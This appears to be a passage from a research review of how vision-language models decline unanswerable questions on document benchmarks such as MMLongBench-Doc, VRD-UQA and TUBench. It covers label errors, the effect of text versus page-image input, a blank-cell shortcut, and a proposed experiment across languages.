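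Annotators can easily get "unanswerable" labels wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the original benchmark's entries. Fourteen questions labelled unanswerable had a definite answer in the document. Another fourteen asked about something visibly absent from the document, such as bicycles in a street photograph, where "none" is as good a reply as declining. Together, these 28 questions make up about one in eight of those originally labelled unanswerable. The original answer key was also inconsistent. Of the 287 questions beginning "how many", it answered 14 with 0 and 56 with "Not answerable", although some questions in the two groups were almost identical in form.

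Under Zhang's rule, a model can answer "none" if the place named in the question exists and the thing asked about is verifiably absent from it. It should still decline if the question is about a figure the document doesn't have or a subject it doesn't cover, such as a microwave in a dishwasher manual. A model that sees the street photograph can answer that it shows no bicycles, but a model given only the extracted text can't check this and should decline. The correct label therefore depends on the form of the input, much as the labels for knowledge gaps depend on the language.

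Zhang, who works for the document software company PageIndex, looked for labeling errors among questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit. This method readily finds answerable questions labeled "unanswerable" but can easily miss unanswerable questions labeled as answerable. The fact that only two corrections were for the latter error is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

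### The same pages as text and as images

For the text version, Ma and colleagues extracted the words with character-recognition software. For the other version, they gave the models pictures of the pages. Their published scores also allow an estimate of how often each model declined answerable questions. The benchmark's F1 score combines the share of answerable questions that a model gets right with the share of its given answers that are right. If *A* is the number of answerable questions, *C* the number of those answered correctly and *G* the number of answers given, then

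F1 = 2*C* / (*A* + *G*), so *G* = 2*C*/F1 − *A*.

With text, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 165 of the 859 answerable questions right and had an F1 of 0.248, which implies that it gave about 470 answers in total. About 60 of those were to unanswerable questions, so it must have answered roughly 410 of the answerable ones and declined the rest, about half.

| Model and input | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined (estimate) | Right answers when one page holds the evidence |
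|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, text | 30.9% | about 5% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, images | 7.6% | under 5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o, text | 18.6% | about 5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o, images | 20.2% | under 5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 73.4% | about 50% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, images | 69.2% | about 40% | 21.1% |

GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly from images than from text, but it was hardly better at declining the unanswerable ones. Gemini scored high in the first column largely because it declined so many questions, both answerable and unanswerable.

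Claude's result looks most like a habit of declining in text that didn't carry over to images. Claude read the images somewhat worse than the text, which should have made it decline more often, but it almost stopped declining. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers cut off Claude's text at 32,000 tokens (word pieces), which gave it more reason to decline when it read the longest documents as text. They also combined pages into shared images to stay within its 20-image limit, which can make small print hard to read. *InSight-doc* (2026), a method for inspecting long documents visually, suggests that missing visual details may increase the risk of invented answers.

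Text extraction also loses charts and photographs, so some questions can be answered from the page but not from the extracted text. Zhang marks 314 of the revised benchmark's 1,071 questions as needing information found only in the page image, such as colour or layout. A model assigned these labels and nobody checked them, but they are a better starting point than the original tags for charts and figures. Of the questions with chart or figure tags, 231 can be answered from the text alone, often because the number is printed on the chart.

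Newer models read page images well. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) selected 270 questions from the same benchmark, all answerable from text and tables. The table shows accuracy when models were given only the document containing the answer.

| Model | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 81.4% |

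Every question in this test has an answer. The prompt let the models reply "Not answerable", but the scorer counted those replies as errors, so the scores don't separate false abstentions from wrong answers. They therefore can't show whether a model abstained less on page images than on text, a difference that poor reading would be unlikely to explain.

Luo and colleagues also collected related documents that don't contain the answer. Adding four of these to the text lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy to 70.7%, compared with 74.8% for four unrelated documents. The related documents could also be a good test of abstention. Replacing the source with one of them would make each question unanswerable without changing its wording, and the experimenter could supply that document as text or as images.

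### Swapped names

*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) tests more recent models on questions that are slightly wrong. Its benchmark, VRD-UQA, replaces names, dates and other details in a question with others of the same type from elsewhere in the document, so a model can't detect the fault by looking for words that aren't in the document. In one case, a question about the holidays in 2009 with the most driving deaths became one about a "timeframe" in 2011.

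The researchers produced 2,176 altered questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which had no answer. People reviewed the questions it marked as unanswerable and found it was right about 97% of the time. The final set has 593 questions drawn from two older collections, DUDE and MPDocVQA.

Each model received one to three pages at a time. Page accuracy is the average share of these sets of pages for which the model correctly replied that there was no answer. Document accuracy is the share of questions for which it gave that reply on every set.

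| Model | DUDE, page | DUDE, document | MPDocVQA, page | MPDocVQA, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.4% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5% | 46.0% | 88.1% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.6% | 50.3% | 83.8% | 39.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.1% | 32.6% | 81.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.8% | 21.4% | 77.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-4 | 24.8% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 3.7% |

OpenAI's o3 is missing from the table because its published scores can't all be right. In the main results, all eight of its DUDE scores are exactly 2.5 points above GPT-4.1-mini's. One of these scores is 9.2%, for a group of 15 questions according to the paper's online supplement. That score is impossible with 15 questions, because one correct response would give 6.7% and two would give 13.3%.

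Document accuracy depends heavily on length. If a model is right on each page with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it is right on all *n* pages with probability *pⁿ*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's per-page accuracy of 0.881 gives 0.881⁷, or about 0.41, for a seven-page document. This is not far from the 0.49 it achieved on MPDocVQA, where documents average about seven pages. A model can therefore score badly here by making one mistake in seven attempts, without misunderstanding how the pages fit together, although Napolitano and colleagues conclude that understanding the whole document is crucial.

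The models were best at rejecting questions when the swap changed a place or a number, and worst when it changed a reference to the document's structure, such as "figure" to "table". Questions were also harder to reject when the swapped-in detail appeared on the page in view. Figures and tables were harder than plain text. On MPDocVQA, GPT-4.1-mini's page accuracy was 61% for text, 49% for tables and 45% for figures.

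In VRD-UQA, models did better with a hint prompt or with extracted text alongside the page image, and best with both. Part of the problem may therefore be that models read the image incompletely, but VRD-UQA never replaces the image with text, so it doesn't compare the two inputs. It also has no answerable questions, so some of the differences between models may come from how cautious they are.

Jang (2026) describes VinQA, a document training dataset from LG AI Research with about 42,700 training questions and some unanswerable items. VinQA takes some of its documents from MMLongBench-Doc, so anyone who trains on it and tests on that benchmark should first check for overlap.

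### The blank-cell shortcut

*TUBench* contains 400 questions about pictures of tables, half of them unanswerable. It makes a question unanswerable by hiding one cell that the answer depends on, without changing the question. In one example, the question is whether a football team's left midfielder or centre midfielder took more shots, and the centre midfielder's misses are hidden.

He and Chen trained a probe to predict answerability from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations for the images, without the questions. Its accuracy was 61% across TUBench but 99.67% in its best category. They attribute the higher accuracy to the blanked tables. The answerable tables come unaltered from an older dataset, so a blank is enough to identify a table as unanswerable.

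*TUBench* tests whether blank cells give models a shortcut for spotting unanswerable questions. With an irrelevant cell hidden in the tables for 168 answerable questions, commercial models did about as well as with the complete tables. The paper concludes that the blanks provide no shortcut. This control shows that those models weren't declining just because they saw a blank, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from training. Training rewards any cue that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and a blank is much easier to detect than missing evidence.

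A cue like this can make trained abstention look more general than it is. He and Chen's trained 3B model improved far more on TUBench's tables than on its other images, and leaving out the tables cuts its average accuracy gain from 5.7 points to about 2. The model may have detected that a necessary number was missing, or it may have learned from photographs with hidden details to decline whenever something is visibly covered. Repeating TUBench's control with the trained model would help tell these explanations apart.

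Translating the questions doesn't remove the cue. If a researcher translated them into Telugu and kept the same tables, a model that declined to answer whenever it reached a blank would score perfectly without understanding any Telugu. The result would look like transfer to a new language and a new input type at once.

Paired items fix this by asking two questions about a table with the same blank, only one of which depends on the missing value. In the football table, the left midfielder took 29 shots, the centre midfielder 20 and the right forward 2. Hiding one cell in each of two versions of the table gives four items.

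| Question | Centre midfielder's misses hidden | Right forward's misses hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Who took more shots, the left or the centre midfielder? | Unanswerable | Left midfielder |
| Who took more shots, the left midfielder or the right forward? | Left midfielder | Unanswerable |

Each table and each question now appears in unanswerable items exactly half the time, so a probe given only the table or only the question can't beat chance. When credit requires handling all four items correctly, a model that always answers scores zero, as does one that declines whenever there is a blank.

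### Changing language and input type together

The dog owner could ask in Telugu about a photograph of her dog, an English leaflet or a Telugu leaflet. In the first two cases, her question is the only Telugu the model has to understand. In the third, it also has to read Telugu script from an image. Gorodissky and colleagues found that, in text, several models did much better when the passage was in English and only the question was in another language, so the Telugu leaflet is probably the hardest case.

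The closest evidence is indirect. The geometry questions in *TUBench* were originally written in Chinese, and in the unanswerable ones neither the text nor the diagram gives a necessary condition. GPT-4o judged whether these questions were answerable with 55.1% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for questions about photographs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.4% and 80.6%. But the two sets differ in subject and type of fault as well as language, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of Chinese, which is a high-resource language anyway. Yao and colleagues tested voice assistant requests in 51 languages, but used text rather than recordings. Neither result shows how a model trained to abstain on English text would handle an image, document or recording in a low-resource language.

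Converting everything to English text would avoid both changes but can lose evidence. In Nesterenko and colleagues' English test, the system that read transcripts answered far more of the unanswerable questions when the speech was human and harder to transcribe. A Telugu recording would need translation as well as transcription, which adds another source of error.

A direct test would use one open model that accepts text, images and audio. The experimenter would write paired passages and questions in English, have people translate them into Hindi and Telugu, and prepare each passage as text, as a page image and as a recording by a native speaker. The questions would be typed in the same language as the passage. This gives nine conditions, and only English text would be used in the main training run.

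The comparison models would be the model before fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned only on answerable English questions, and eight more copies, each trained to abstain in one of the other conditions. The score would be the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. For each condition, *r* would be the gain in score from English text training divided by the gain from training in that condition, with both gains measured from the copy trained only on answerable questions. Because *r* becomes unstable when direct training hardly helps, the experimenter should also report both gains.

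Suppose *r* is 0.6 for Telugu text and 0.5 for English page images. If the two changes cause independent losses, *r* for Telugu page images should be about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A value of 0.1 would mean the combination does extra harm, perhaps because the image encoder passes on too little of the Telugu script for the trained abstention to work. A value near 0.5 would suggest that the same weakness causes both losses, such as a tendency to answer whenever the input differs from the training data. Probes in each condition could show whether the signal or the decision had failed. A smaller version with only English and Telugu, each as text and as page images, would be enough to test whether the losses multiply.
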